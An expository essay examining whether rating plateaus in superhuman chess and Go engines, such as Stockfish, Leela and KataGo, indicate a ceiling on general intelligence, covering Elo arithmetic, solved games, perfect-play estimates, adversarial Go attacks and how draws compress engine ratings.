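# What Plateaus in Narrow Superhuman AI Reveal About Ceilings on General Intelligence

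## The question and the five explanations of a plateau

A plateau is a period in which measured performance rises slowly or not at all, although effort or computing power keeps growing. Several well-known AI programs seem to have reached one after surpassing every human in their field. Chess programs, known as engines, have the longest record. On the long-game list of the Computer Chess Index (2026), the leading engine, Stockfish, rose from 3,383 points with its January 2020 version to 3,605 with its April 2022 version, a gain of 222 points in a little over two years. It gained only 22 more in nearly four years, reaching 3,627 with its January 2026 version. Stockfish is still improving, however, and its team reports that the next release, version 19, gained up to 44 points in tests against its predecessor.

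The highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. Chess engines' progress slowed hundreds of points above that, and people draw different lessons from the slowdown. The novelist Hugh Howey, in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, takes the slowdown "somewhere over 3,500" as a hint that intelligence cannot grow without limit, and expects computers to meet "a limit similar to ours, but at some multiple beyond us". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) draws a milder conclusion, that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Its example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess in under a day. The paper says AlphaZero could beat all the world's grandmasters working together, but also rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years.

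Google DeepMind's own researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the record. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites superhuman programs for chess, Go and protein structure as a "proof of concept" that human ability is no ceiling for machines, and reports finding no principled reason why progress should stop at the level of the most capable people. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also think that a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for AI systems working in large groups.

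Chess engines passed the best humans by a wide margin, and then their ratings flattened. Everyone in this dispute can accept those facts. They disagree about what a plateau in one game shows about intelligence in general.

### Narrow, superhuman and general

A narrow system is a program built or trained for one kind of task. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives chess programs and AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as examples, and says they cannot transfer their skill to other work. "Narrow" describes the finished program, not the technique used to make it. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality, where each rung reduces the work a programmer must do to make a computer perform a new task. AlphaZero's training method is fairly high on that ladder because it needs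 little more than a description of a game and enough computing power, but the chess program it produces can only play chess.

Superhuman performance, the top level in a table of AI capability by Morris and colleagues, means doing better at a task than every human. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table with AlphaFold, AlphaZero and Stockfish in the superhuman narrow cell. Because the standard is relative to people, a program that meets it may be very close to the best possible performance or far from it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of Carlsen, who is the best human chess player there has been, though computers can easily play much better.

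The margin also differs from task to task. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* contrasts chess with multiplication, where computers outperform people by far more. It suggests that the gap is smaller in chess because the human brain handles the game's strategic patterns reasonably well.

General intelligence is harder to define. Morris and colleagues require competence at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Genewein and colleagues use a more formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. A program that excels in only one domain meets neither standard, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude AlphaFold and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo.

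*AI Must Embrace Specialization* denies that human intelligence is general, and Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses the view that intelligence is capability per unit of input, so a system that learns the same skill from less data or computing power is more intelligent. On the broad reading, a general ceiling would limit how capable any mind could be across many kinds of task, while on the efficiency reading it would limit how little data or computing power a mind could need to learn its skills, and the two limits need not coincide.

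### What a rating measures

Chess ratings follow a system by Arpad Elo, and the numbers have meaning only through one formula. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Suppose A is rated 2,600 and B is rated 2,500. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, A should collect 64% of the points. This expected score is different from A's chance of winning, because A could score 64 points in 100 games with either 64 wins and 36 losses or 28 wins and 72 draws.

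The constant 400 in the Elo formula is partly a historical accident. According to the course notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), American chess officials already sorted players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo chose the constant so that a player one class above an opponent would score roughly 75% (the formula gives 76%). Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one.

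The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding a thousand points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. A rating from one pool of players therefore does not automatically carry over to another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares an engine's rating of 3,643 with Carlsen's 2,882 and calculates an expected score of 98.8% for the engine. The arithmetic is right, but the engine's rating comes from games against other engines and Carlsen's from games against people, so the gap is accurate only to the extent that the two lists share a scale.

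The Elo scale is also logarithmic. Ord points out that each rating corresponds to an underlying strength. The odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths, and Elo is the logarithm of strength. Gaining 100 points multiplies a player's odds by about 1.8, whether the player starts at 1,500 or 3,500. A steady rise in Elo is therefore linear progress in rating and exponential progress in strength. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten concedes that the two scales make identical predictions but argues that Elo is the natural one, because chess officials chose it to classify human players long before this debate. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

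Replacing a number with its logarithm changes the shape of a curve, but not whether or when it stops rising. However, a measure with a fixed maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, can plateau even while the underlying ability keeps improving.

### How a game engine works

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes all chess engines as doing roughly two things, searching ahead through possible moves and evaluating the positions at the end of the search. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on, which produces a branching tree of positions. At some depth it stops and scores each position by how promising it looks. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its best move, until every move available now has a value. With ten possible moves a turn, there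 are 10,000 positions after four turns and 1,000,000 after six, so engines skip branches that cannot affect the choice. Programmers long wrote the evaluation rules by hand from human chess knowledge, as *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains. Nearly all modern engines have since followed AlphaZero in using a neural network, which learns to score positions from examples, and the Stockfish team removed the last of its handwritten evaluation in 2024. Search still matters a great deal, and *Diversifying AI* (2023) observes that modern engines tend to blunder when they can search only a little.

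An engine can improve by searching deeper, wasting less of its search, or judging positions more accurately. Progress on each can slow for its own reasons.

### Five ways for a curve to flatten

**Task ceiling.** A task ceiling is the point at which the task allows no better performance. Two careful adults will draw every game of noughts and crosses, and further study will not improve either of them, because neither makes mistakes. Chess also has a ceiling at perfect play, whatever rating that corresponds to. A player at the ceiling makes no errors. Where someone has worked out the right answers exactly, one can compare the program's choices with them, and a program that still makes errors has room to improve, even if its rating has stopped rising.

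In prediction, the task ceiling takes the form of irreducible error. No method will call more than half of fair coin tosses correctly in the long run, and no method can be sure of matching a reference answer that is itself off by a random amount. Repeating the measurement and seeing how far the results disagree gives an idea of how much error of this sort there is. The term needs some care, though. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports a proposal by Hestness and colleagues that a model may enter an "irreducible error region" once it has extracted everything relevant from a fixed training set with a fixed architecture. More data or another design might shift that boundary, so some of the error there is irreducible only for that model. (Hestness and colleagues found such a region only in a simplified toy experiment.)

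A **measurement ceiling** occurs when a test can no longer show differences in skill. A good pupil and a national spelling champion may both score twenty on a test of twenty common words, but a harder list would separate them. The sign of a measurement ceiling is that competitors who tie on the old test get different scores on a new one. A bounded scale can also squeeze large differences into small ones long before scores tie. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% reliability gains less than one percentage point but fails a tenth as often. Ord gives the extreme case, in which the average time between failures goes to infinity while the percentage of correct answers approaches 100.

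Usefulness can level off in much the same way. *Increased Compute Efficiency* mentions a voice-controlled application with a fixed set of commands, where better recognition of rare words makes no difference to the user. Anyone who judged the speech model by that application would see a plateau while the model kept improving.

**Method ceiling.** A person who types with two fingers gets faster for a while and then stops improving, at a speed a touch typist easily passes. Going faster would take a different technique rather than more practice. Ord lists several limits of this sort for AI as a whole: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the most intelligent system that could run on the same computing power. The evidence for a method ceiling is a new technique that goes well past the old level on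 the same test with comparable resources. This evidence tends to come late, and until it does, a method ceiling can look exactly like a task ceiling. Failing to find a better technique is only weak evidence that none exists.

**Shrinking returns to inputs.** A pollster must question about four times as many people each time they want to halve a poll's margin of error. Greater precision is always possible, but it soon becomes too expensive. Game engines have a similar problem because the number of possible move sequences grows so fast as they look further ahead. Thompson and colleagues, who assembled records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. The programs' computing power grew by about 38% a year, which at that rate corresponds to about 34 of the 37.6 points they gained each year. If computing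 power had stopped growing, most of the progress would probably have stopped too, even with no ceiling nearby.

To recognise shrinking returns, one has to plot performance against the input on a logarithmic scale, rather than against time. If each tenfold increase in the input keeps producing about the same gain, the returns are shrinking in the ordinary way. If the gain per tenfold increase falls towards zero, a ceiling of some kind is the better guess.

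**A limit on intelligence itself.** A general ceiling would be a permanent limit on any mind, however built, and it would show up in all tasks together, much as thirty hours without sleep makes a person worse at driving, arithmetic and following conversations. Some such limit surely exists. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, a mathematical agent that by construction achieves the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. No computer can run it, and real systems can only approximate it from below. Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that started from an unfair position, and might fail to predict a chaotic process. The last two are task ceilings, and none of these points places the limit near the human level.

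If general intelligence had a low ceiling, performance would stall across many unrelated tasks that still had room for improvement, and it would stay stalled even when people introduced harder tests, new methods and far more computing power.

More than one of the five explanations can be true at once. A chess engine could be close to perfect play, and the test could be too easy to show its remaining progress, while each further point takes more computing power than the last. The disputed inference is that general intelligence must have a ceiling not far above human level because narrow programs far above human level have plateaued. It leaves out these other explanations and attributes the plateaus to a limit on intelligence itself.

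## Perfect play and how far superhuman programs are from it

A chess engine's rating might flatten because the engine has almost no mistakes left to remove. Checking this requires knowing how a player who made no mistakes would play. That has an exact answer in games like chess, where luck plays no part and both players see the whole board, but nobody has been able to compute it for chess.

### Working backwards from the end

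Retrograde analysis labels each position in a game a win, loss or draw by working backward from the final positions, where the rules settle the result. A position one move from the end is a win for the player to move if some legal move reaches a final position that wins for that player, a loss if every legal move gives the opponent a win, and a draw otherwise. The same rule then gives a value to positions two moves from the end, then three, and so on back to the start. Positions where play could continue forever, with neither player able to force a win, count as draws. A mistake is a move that worsens the result the position allowed, and perfect play is play without mistakes.

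A computer can calculate perfect play for noughts and crosses in an instant, because players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders. The game is a draw if both sides play perfectly.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, is also a draw under perfect play. The team began in 1989 and worked backwards from the end of the game until it had the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. It then searched forwards from the opening until the lines needed for the proof reached positions in this database. The forward search covered only about 10^14 positions, because proving that one side can draw requires just one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

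Othello, with roughly 10^28 positions, took another sixteen years to solve. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, identified 2,587 early-game positions whose values would together settle the result. A modified version of a strong Othello program then searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions to confirm those values. With perfect play, Othello is also a draw. Expert players had predicted the result in both games.

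Checkers and Othello therefore have known task ceilings. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat a program that follows either proof. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player who ever lived, may have come close to the ceiling, since he lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. If the margin above Tinsley was small, that reflects the limits of checkers, and we can't infer from it how much more capable than Tinsley a mind could be at other things.

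Chess is much further from a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it has 10^40 to 10^50 positions, and complete tables of perfect play exist only for positions with seven pieces or fewer. Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next famous game to be solved, but thinks this might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

A perfect player may not score especially well against opponents who make mistakes. Takizawa's program never loses, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunder, and the checkers proof likewise may not contain the winning reply to a losing move. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally perfect, however easy it makes the opponent's next move. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that plays another solved game and ranks drawn positions by how hard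 they are for the opponent to hold. Against opponents who can make mistakes, it is more likely to win than a program that treats all draws alike. So two perfect players could have quite different ratings, and an engine that makes occasional mistakes but sets good traps could score more points against ordinary opponents than a perfect player with no preference among draws.

### Why a perfect player has a finite rating

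Ed Felten's Princeton CITP essay gives a simple argument that no chess player's rating can rise forever. Suppose Alice makes a mistake on 1% of her moves and plays 50 moves a game. She averages one mistake every two games, so at least half of her games contain none. In those games she plays as well as a perfect opponent and scores half the points. Even if she loses all her other games, she scores at least 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. By the Elo formula, this puts her at most about 191 points below a perfect player (400 × log10(0.75/0.25)), which Felten rounds to 200.

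The argument works whether or not chess is a draw. If White can force a win, Alice wins her flawless games with White and loses those with Black, so she still averages half a point.

If mistakes also fall independently of one another, the chance of a flawless game is (1 − p)^50, where p is the error rate per move, and the bound becomes sharper:

| Error rate per move | Games without a mistake | Minimum score against perfect play | Maximum rating gap |
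|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 48% | 17 |
| 1% | 61% | 30% | 145 |
| 5% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 559 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 1,035 |

The gap between any player and perfect play is finite, but the bound on it is useful only when the player rarely makes mistakes. A player who picks at random from about 35 legal moves on each of 40 turns will play a flawless game roughly once in 10^62 attempts. This puts perfect play at most about 25,000 Elo points above random play, a bound too loose to be useful.

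Felten chose 1% to illustrate the argument. Nobody can measure a chess engine's real error rate over whole games, because nobody knows which moves are mistakes.

### Estimates of 3,600 and 4,000

Ken Regan, a computer scientist who develops software for catching chess cheats, tried to get round this by letting an engine judge the moves. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, used an engine called Rybka 3 to estimate how much value players of different strengths lose per move, measured roughly in pawns. Players rated 2,200 lost an average of 0.088, and players rated 2,700 lost 0.057. A straight line through the results gives

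rating = 3,571 − 15,413 × average error

An average error of zero corresponds to a rating of 3,571. In his 2017 essay *Truth From Zero?*, Regan still put perfect play no higher than 3,500 or 3,600, though he noted that many others thought this too low.

The estimate assumes that the line stays straight for almost 900 points beyond the strongest players used to fit it. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) defends this by citing how closely such lines fit the data, but a close fit between 2,200 and 2,700 is weak evidence about the line at 3,500. The choice of Rybka 3 as judge is a bigger problem, because a player who always copied its first choice would have an average error of zero while repeating all of its mistakes. Regan does say that the figure holds "from the vantage" of Rybka 3.

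Regan also has an argument for a rating ceiling that doesn't rely on an engine's evaluations. Suppose a player rated 2,800, such as the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent. That is 1% of the points, which corresponds to a rating gap of 798, so the opponent's rating could not exceed about 3,600. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed draw rate. If Kramnik could draw only one game in five hundred, the same calculation would give 4,000.

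By 2017 Regan had based the guess on engines instead of people, assuming that a slightly randomised version of a champion program would score at least 10–15% against any strategy. Those scores correspond to rating gaps of 301 to 382 points. Adding the gaps to Stockfish's rating at the time, 3,226 in the TCEC engine championship, gives a ceiling between about 3,530 and 3,610. Peter Gerdes, commenting on the essay, objected that a perfect player with unlimited computing power could steer the game towards positions where the engine was likely to go wrong. Gerdes also doubted that engines often play whole games without a mistake, given how often they disagree about the best move. Regan replied that a future program could disprove the assumption by scoring over 90% against the randomised Stockfish.

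Later progress casts some doubt on that assumption. Stockfish gained 244 points on one rating list between January 2020 and January 2026, which means the older version would be expected to score about 20% against the newer one, and Regan was talking about an even older version. However, today's list ratings above 3,600 do not directly refute Regan's number, because the lists use different scales. In 2017, Stockfish was rated above 3,400 by CCRL but 3,226 by TCEC, and Regan regarded the TCEC ratings as closer to the human scale.

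The higher estimate, around 4,000, comes from Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argues that chess is essentially a draw and that a player who calculates deeply enough can always force one. Once both players can do this, neither can win, and more skill won't raise a rating. This explains why there should be a ceiling, but Friedel gives no way to calculate it and presents 4,000 as a personal estimate. A reader commenting on the article recalled estimating about 3,800 in around 2010 by extrapolating the rising share of draws in games between engines, and now thinks 3,700 might be closer.

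Nobody has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play, but *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012) says that almost everyone believes it is, and that the game should remain a draw "even after a few small slips". Friedel's argument requires chess to be a draw, but Felten's bound doesn't. Regan's guesses would be much less plausible if chess were not a draw, because they assume that a weaker player can sometimes draw against a perfect one.

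Estimates of the rating ceiling differ by about 400 points. The best engines of 2017 were already close to the lower estimate, Regan's 3,600, but well below the higher one. Using Regan's figure and a rating of about 3,500 for AlphaZero, Felten calculated that AlphaZero would score 36% against a perfect player and expected ratings to level off within a few years.

### Tests where the right answers are available

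In 2017, Regan suggested a more direct check by testing AlphaZero on endgame positions whose values are recorded in complete tables, known as tablebases. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran such a test on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. They gave it every position with three or four pieces in which a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so taking longer to win was not a mistake.

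Leela has a neural network that suggests moves and a search that checks them. The team tested a strong network and a barely trained one, with and without a small search of 400 simulations per move. Across the 20.6 million four-piece positions, the numbers of mistakes were:

| | No search | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

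The strong network with search made no mistakes in positions with three pieces and about one mistake per 29,000 positions with four. Some of the remaining mistakes took many simulations to correct. In one winning position, Leela kept choosing a drawing move until the search reached about 12,000 simulations.

An error rate of one in 29,000 would put a player within a point or so of perfection on Felten's reckoning, but four-piece endings are about the simplest positions in chess, and error rates rise as pieces are added. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested both programs on endings with up to five pieces, without search and at a setting of about 2,850 Elo, well below full strength. Each made mistakes in 1–2% of positions overall, but with a bishop and knight against a pawn, Stockfish spoiled 4.3% of the wins and 7.5% of the draws. A small search sharply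 reduced errors in the four-piece cases where the team tried it. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, report that some difficult five-piece endings remain far beyond even the strongest Leela network with a deep search.

Husna and Müller's own experiments concern Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to them. Solving the game exactly on a full-size board is infeasible, but some endgame puzzles can be solved because most of the territory is already safe and the remaining fights do not affect each other. A solver can work out each fight separately and combine the results. The researchers used this solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In the original puzzles, White can win by half a point, the smallest possible margin, so one mistake is enough to lose.

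KataGo then played matches against the solver from positions along the solver's winning lines. It kept the win in 90.8% of these matches when searching 500 positions per move, and it won every match from a second, easier set. On the 22 original puzzles, which often have only one or two winning moves, it found a correct move 73.6% of the time when searching 100 positions. Searching more positions improved the results at first, then made them worse. In one puzzle, KataGo searched more than 200,000 positions and still missed the only winning move, estimating its chance of winning at below 40% throughout.

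These puzzles are unusual, and a program that fails one in ten of them may do better in endgames from ordinary play. But they show that a program can be far better than any human and still lose from a winning position. Husna and Müller mention a similar surprise in awari, a board game played with seeds in pits. When John Romein and Henri Bal solved the game, they found that two leading programs with a reputation for nearly perfect play had chosen a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

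None of these tests measures how many rating points a program is below perfect play in a full game of chess or Go. Researchers can measure that gap only in smaller games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, because the program MoHex plays it perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The paper sets MoHex's rating to zero, so every other program's rating is its distance below perfect play.

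### Mistakes that a beginner can see

The strongest programs make some obvious errors. A fortress is a chess position where one side has far fewer pieces but has sealed itself off so that the other side cannot break in. The forum essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which Black can move the king back and forth forever while White's extra rooks have nothing to attack. A beginner can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as a clear win for White until its search gets close to the fifty-move rule, which ends a game as a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to the essay, Leela does no better on such positions.

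This is one constructed example from a forum post, where a commenter notes that developers have recently made some progress on fortresses. Still, the example is consistent with how engines work. In a fortress, nothing changes within the depth an engine can search, so the engine still evaluates a large advantage in pieces as a large advantage.

Search can also miss a win by spending too little time on the winning move. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a composed puzzle in which White can force checkmate by giving up material. After 60 million positions, Leela had not found the mate and put White's winning chances at about 6%. It had spent 92.5% of its search on one promising alternative and only 7.4% on the winning move, because the sacrifices looked bad until the search reached the mate.

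Researchers have found a weakness in Go programs that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets the program surround it. The program's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. The program responds too late and loses the whole ring. Husna and Müller report that Wang and colleagues trained attacking programs that won over 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 97% against KataGo with some search.

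The ring attack also works against several other superhuman Go programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. All of them use convolutional neural networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbouring patches and may therefore have trouble with a ring that stretches across the board. Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues (2024), in *Vision transformer*, tested this by training a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of the strongest professionals when it searched 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professional players.

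The original attack beat the new program in only 2.5% of games, with the program searching 512 positions per move, a low setting. After some extra training against the program, the attacker won 78% of games even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, also beat it by playing a ring attack by hand. Convolutional networks were therefore not the root cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues did not identify the cause, but their program was trained in the same AlphaZero style as its predecessors, so that style of training is one possibility.

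### Average strength and worst-case strength

A rating is an average over the games a program happens to play. Suppose a program always loses from one kind of position, which turns up once in 10,000 games. Against equal opponents, this weakness lowers its rating by less than a tenth of an Elo point. But if a new opponent learns to bring about that position every time, the program will lose every game. Its rating would not have predicted this, because ratings are calculated on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weaker ones, and that assumption fails when a weaker opponent has learnt one trick.

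The way people build these programs leaves rare weaknesses in place. A program that learns by playing itself gets little practice in positions it seldom reaches. In four-piece endings, Leela's network on its own tended to make more errors in positions when fewer others were the same number of moves from mate. Lack of practice is a likely explanation, but Haque and colleagues had not yet checked how often such positions appeared in the training games. Stockfish's development process can also leave rare weaknesses in place. According to a comment on the fortress essay, every change must pass a long series of test games between versions, and code for detecting fortresses has not historically added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

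Perfect play is a worst-case standard, since a perfect player must hold the best available result against every possible opponent. This creates a problem for using Felten's derivation to judge how close an engine is to the ceiling, because the formula requires the error rate against a perfect opponent, while any estimate would come from games against people and other engines. An opponent who knew the engine's weaknesses could choose lines where it made mistakes more often. If that raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, the maximum gap would grow from 145 points to 559. Regan's slight randomisation of Stockfish guards against an opponent who has memorised one losing line, but it would do little about a weakness as general as the one in Go, where the attacker can build the ring in many ways.

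Games between engines are also a poor way to find weaknesses that the engines share. Most of the leading Go programs could have played each other for years without anyone noticing the ring attack, because none of them could use it.

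## How draws and test conditions flatten a rating curve

Game results also understate the differences in strength between top engines, because most of their games end in draws. A draw counts the same even if one side had to defend for a hundred moves, so an engine can be clearly better than its rival and still score only a little over 50% against it.

### The largest gap a draw rate allows

Suppose engine A never loses to engine B, and a share d of their games end in draws. A scores 1 − d/2, and the Elo formula turns this into

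rating gap = 400 × log10((2 − d)/d)

| Share of draws | A's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 |

A wins every decisive game in all five rows. Even so, A can't be more than 35 rating points ahead if 90% of the games are draws, or more than 7 points ahead if 98% are. Better moves raise A's rating only if they turn draws into wins, so a curve drawn from such games will approach a measurement ceiling and flatten as draws become more common.

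The Stockfish FAQ states that draw rates between engines of similar strength approach 100% from balanced starting positions, especially in longer games and on powerful hardware. It gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which it describes as a convincing victory. By the Elo formula, the winner is about 60 points ahead. An engine that won 117 of 200 games and lost the other 83 would have the same lead, though that result looks much less one-sided. According to the FAQ, measuring small gaps accurately at this level typically takes tens of thousands of games.

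### Starting from unequal positions

Testers reduce draws by starting games from positions that favor one side. Stefan Pohl, who tests chess engines, takes the first six or eight moves of games between strong human players and keeps the positions that an engine evaluates as clearly better for White. The engines being tested play on from there. White's advantage is close to the minimum needed to win, so a small mistake by either side is more likely to change the result.

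The choice of openings strongly affects the rating gap. Pohl's *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* describes a test in which Stockfish 16 played a rival engine, Torch 1, with three minutes per player and one extra second per move. From a standard set of balanced openings, Stockfish won 64 games, lost 20 and drew 916, which put it 15 rating points ahead. From an unbalanced set, it won 375, lost 155 and drew 470, and its lead grew to 78 points. The gap grew because far more games were decisive, even though Stockfish's ratio of wins to losses was lower than with the balanced openings (2.4 against 3.2).

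White's advantage can also be too large. In *UHO 2022 Openings released*, Pohl reports matches between the engines Stockfish 14.1 and KomodoDragon 2.6. Stockfish led by an average of 26 points with balanced openings and by more than 90 with the recommended unbalanced ones. With the most unequal openings in the test, only 27% of games ended in draws, but the lead shrank to 65 points. White was winning whichever engine had the white pieces, so more of the results cancelled out.

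To keep the test fair, each engine plays every opening once with each colour, and testers score the two games as a pair. An engine wins the pair if it takes more than one of the two points, for example by winning with White and drawing with Black. In one of Pohl's later tests, Black won only 39 of 27,000 games, so the result depended almost entirely on how often each engine won with White and drew with Black.

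Game pairs also give a minimum for the number of mistakes an engine makes in whole games, which tablebases cannot provide. A perfect player can't lose a pair, because the starting position guarantees one colour any points it denies the other. An engine that loses a pair must therefore have made at least one mistake that changed a result, even if nobody knows which move it was and the opponent also made mistakes.

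Stockfish's *Useful data* contains a match on which to try this. Version 17, from September 2024, played version 14, from July 2021, with 60 seconds per player and 0.6 extra seconds per move. There were 35,840 pairs from each set of openings:

| | Balanced openings | Unbalanced openings |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won by version 17 | 13,475 | 30,376 |
| Tied pairs | 22,234 | 5,269 |
| Pairs won by version 14 | 131 | 195 |
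| Elo gap | 72 | 164 |

Version 14 made at least one result-changing mistake in 38% of the pairs from balanced openings and in 85% of those from unbalanced ones. The true shares are probably higher, since version 17 will have missed some chances to exploit a mistake. Version 17 lost some pairs, so it wasn't perfect either.

The Elo gap more than doubles between the two columns although the programs are the same. The Stockfish team therefore also calculates a rating from the pairs alone. It divides pairs won by pairs lost, counting a 2–0 win twice, and multiplies the logarithm of the result by 100. That gives 205 for the balanced openings and 221 for the unbalanced ones, so the choice of openings hardly affects this rating. For the same reason, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the project's volunteer testing network sets its pass marks in a normalised form of Elo, so the length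 of a test doesn't depend on the draw rate.

None of these figures is the "real" Elo gap. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the Komodo engine, objected in a reply to Pohl that drawn openings are normal in serious chess and won ones are rare, so testers should choose openings that still look reasonable for Black. Kaufman (2021), in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released*, also warned that a new top engine would get a much higher rating on a shared list if more of its games happened to start from unbalanced positions.

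Another option is to ignore draws, as Schröder did when recalculating a rating list in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws*. Stockfish 13 was rated 4,098, with 1,157 wins and 46 losses against opponents averaging about 3,414. Ignoring draws removes the compression but discards most of the evidence about evenly matched engines. A program with one win and 999 draws against an equal rival would be rated infinitely far ahead of it.

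### The Stockfish record since 2016

The Stockfish team announces a rating gain with most major releases, measured against the previous whole-numbered version. The announcements for Stockfish 15, Stockfish 16, Stockfish 17, Stockfish 18 and Stockfish 19 give these figures:

| Version | Released | Elo gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | April 2022 | 36 | 9 |
| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
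| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | 4 |
| 19 | September 2026 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

The Elo gains look steady. The last four add up to 186 points in about four years and five months, or at most 42 a year. The team put version 11, released in January 2020, 50 points ahead of a predecessor nearly 14 months older, which is a similar rate. But "up to" means these are the best results among several tests, and the team has changed its choice of openings over the years.

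The last column is less encouraging, because the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost has fallen from 12 to a little over 3. Smaller improvements in each release would lower the ratio, but so would a change in test conditions. The two columns also may not describe the same games. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), a page from a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, reproduces release text that links the two figures for version 19 to separate tests.

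The Computer Chess Index uses balanced openings, the same set that produced 92% draws in Pohl's test of Stockfish 16 and Torch. It rates each version at three speeds. Players get 8, 60 or 144 seconds for the whole game, plus an extra 0.08, 0.6 or 1.12 seconds per move. Between version 8, from November 2016, and version 18, from January 2026, Stockfish gained 521 points at the fastest speed, 348 at the middle one and 356 at the slowest. In points per year:

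| Time per player | Nov 2016 to Feb 2021 | Feb 2021 to Jan 2026 | Apr 2022 to Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 77 | 38 | 24 |
| 60 seconds | 59 | 19 | 6 |
| 144 seconds | 54 | 25 | 17 |

Stockfish's progress after February 2021 was about half as fast as before in the fastest and slowest games, and about a third as fast in games at the middle speed. But the earlier period includes the 2020 switch to neural evaluation, which added between 90 and 168 points in a single release. From version 8 to version 11, just before the switch, Stockfish gained 39, 32 and 41 points a year at the three speeds. The pace since February 2021 is about the same as in those years at the fastest speed and about 40% lower at the two slower ones.

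Stockfish's gains have slowed at every speed since April 2022 (last column). They were smallest at the middle speed, at 6 points a year, and draw compression alone can't explain that. Longer games produce more draws, so ratings should have flattened most in the slowest games, yet Stockfish gained 66 points there and only 22 at the middle speed. Some of the difference is probably noise. At the middle speed, the index rates version 15.1 nine points below version 15, which is unlikely to reflect a real decline.

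*VLTC Stockfish testing* (Pohl, 2026) used much longer games, with 30 minutes per player and five extra seconds per move, and started them from unbalanced openings. About 63% ended in draws. Stockfish 16, 17, 18 and 19 were rated 3,811, 3,846, 3,875 and 3,905. Ratings rose by roughly 30 points per release and per year, with no sign of a slowdown between 2023 and 2026. The official gains for versions 17, 18 and 19 add up to 136 points, while Pohl's add up to 94.

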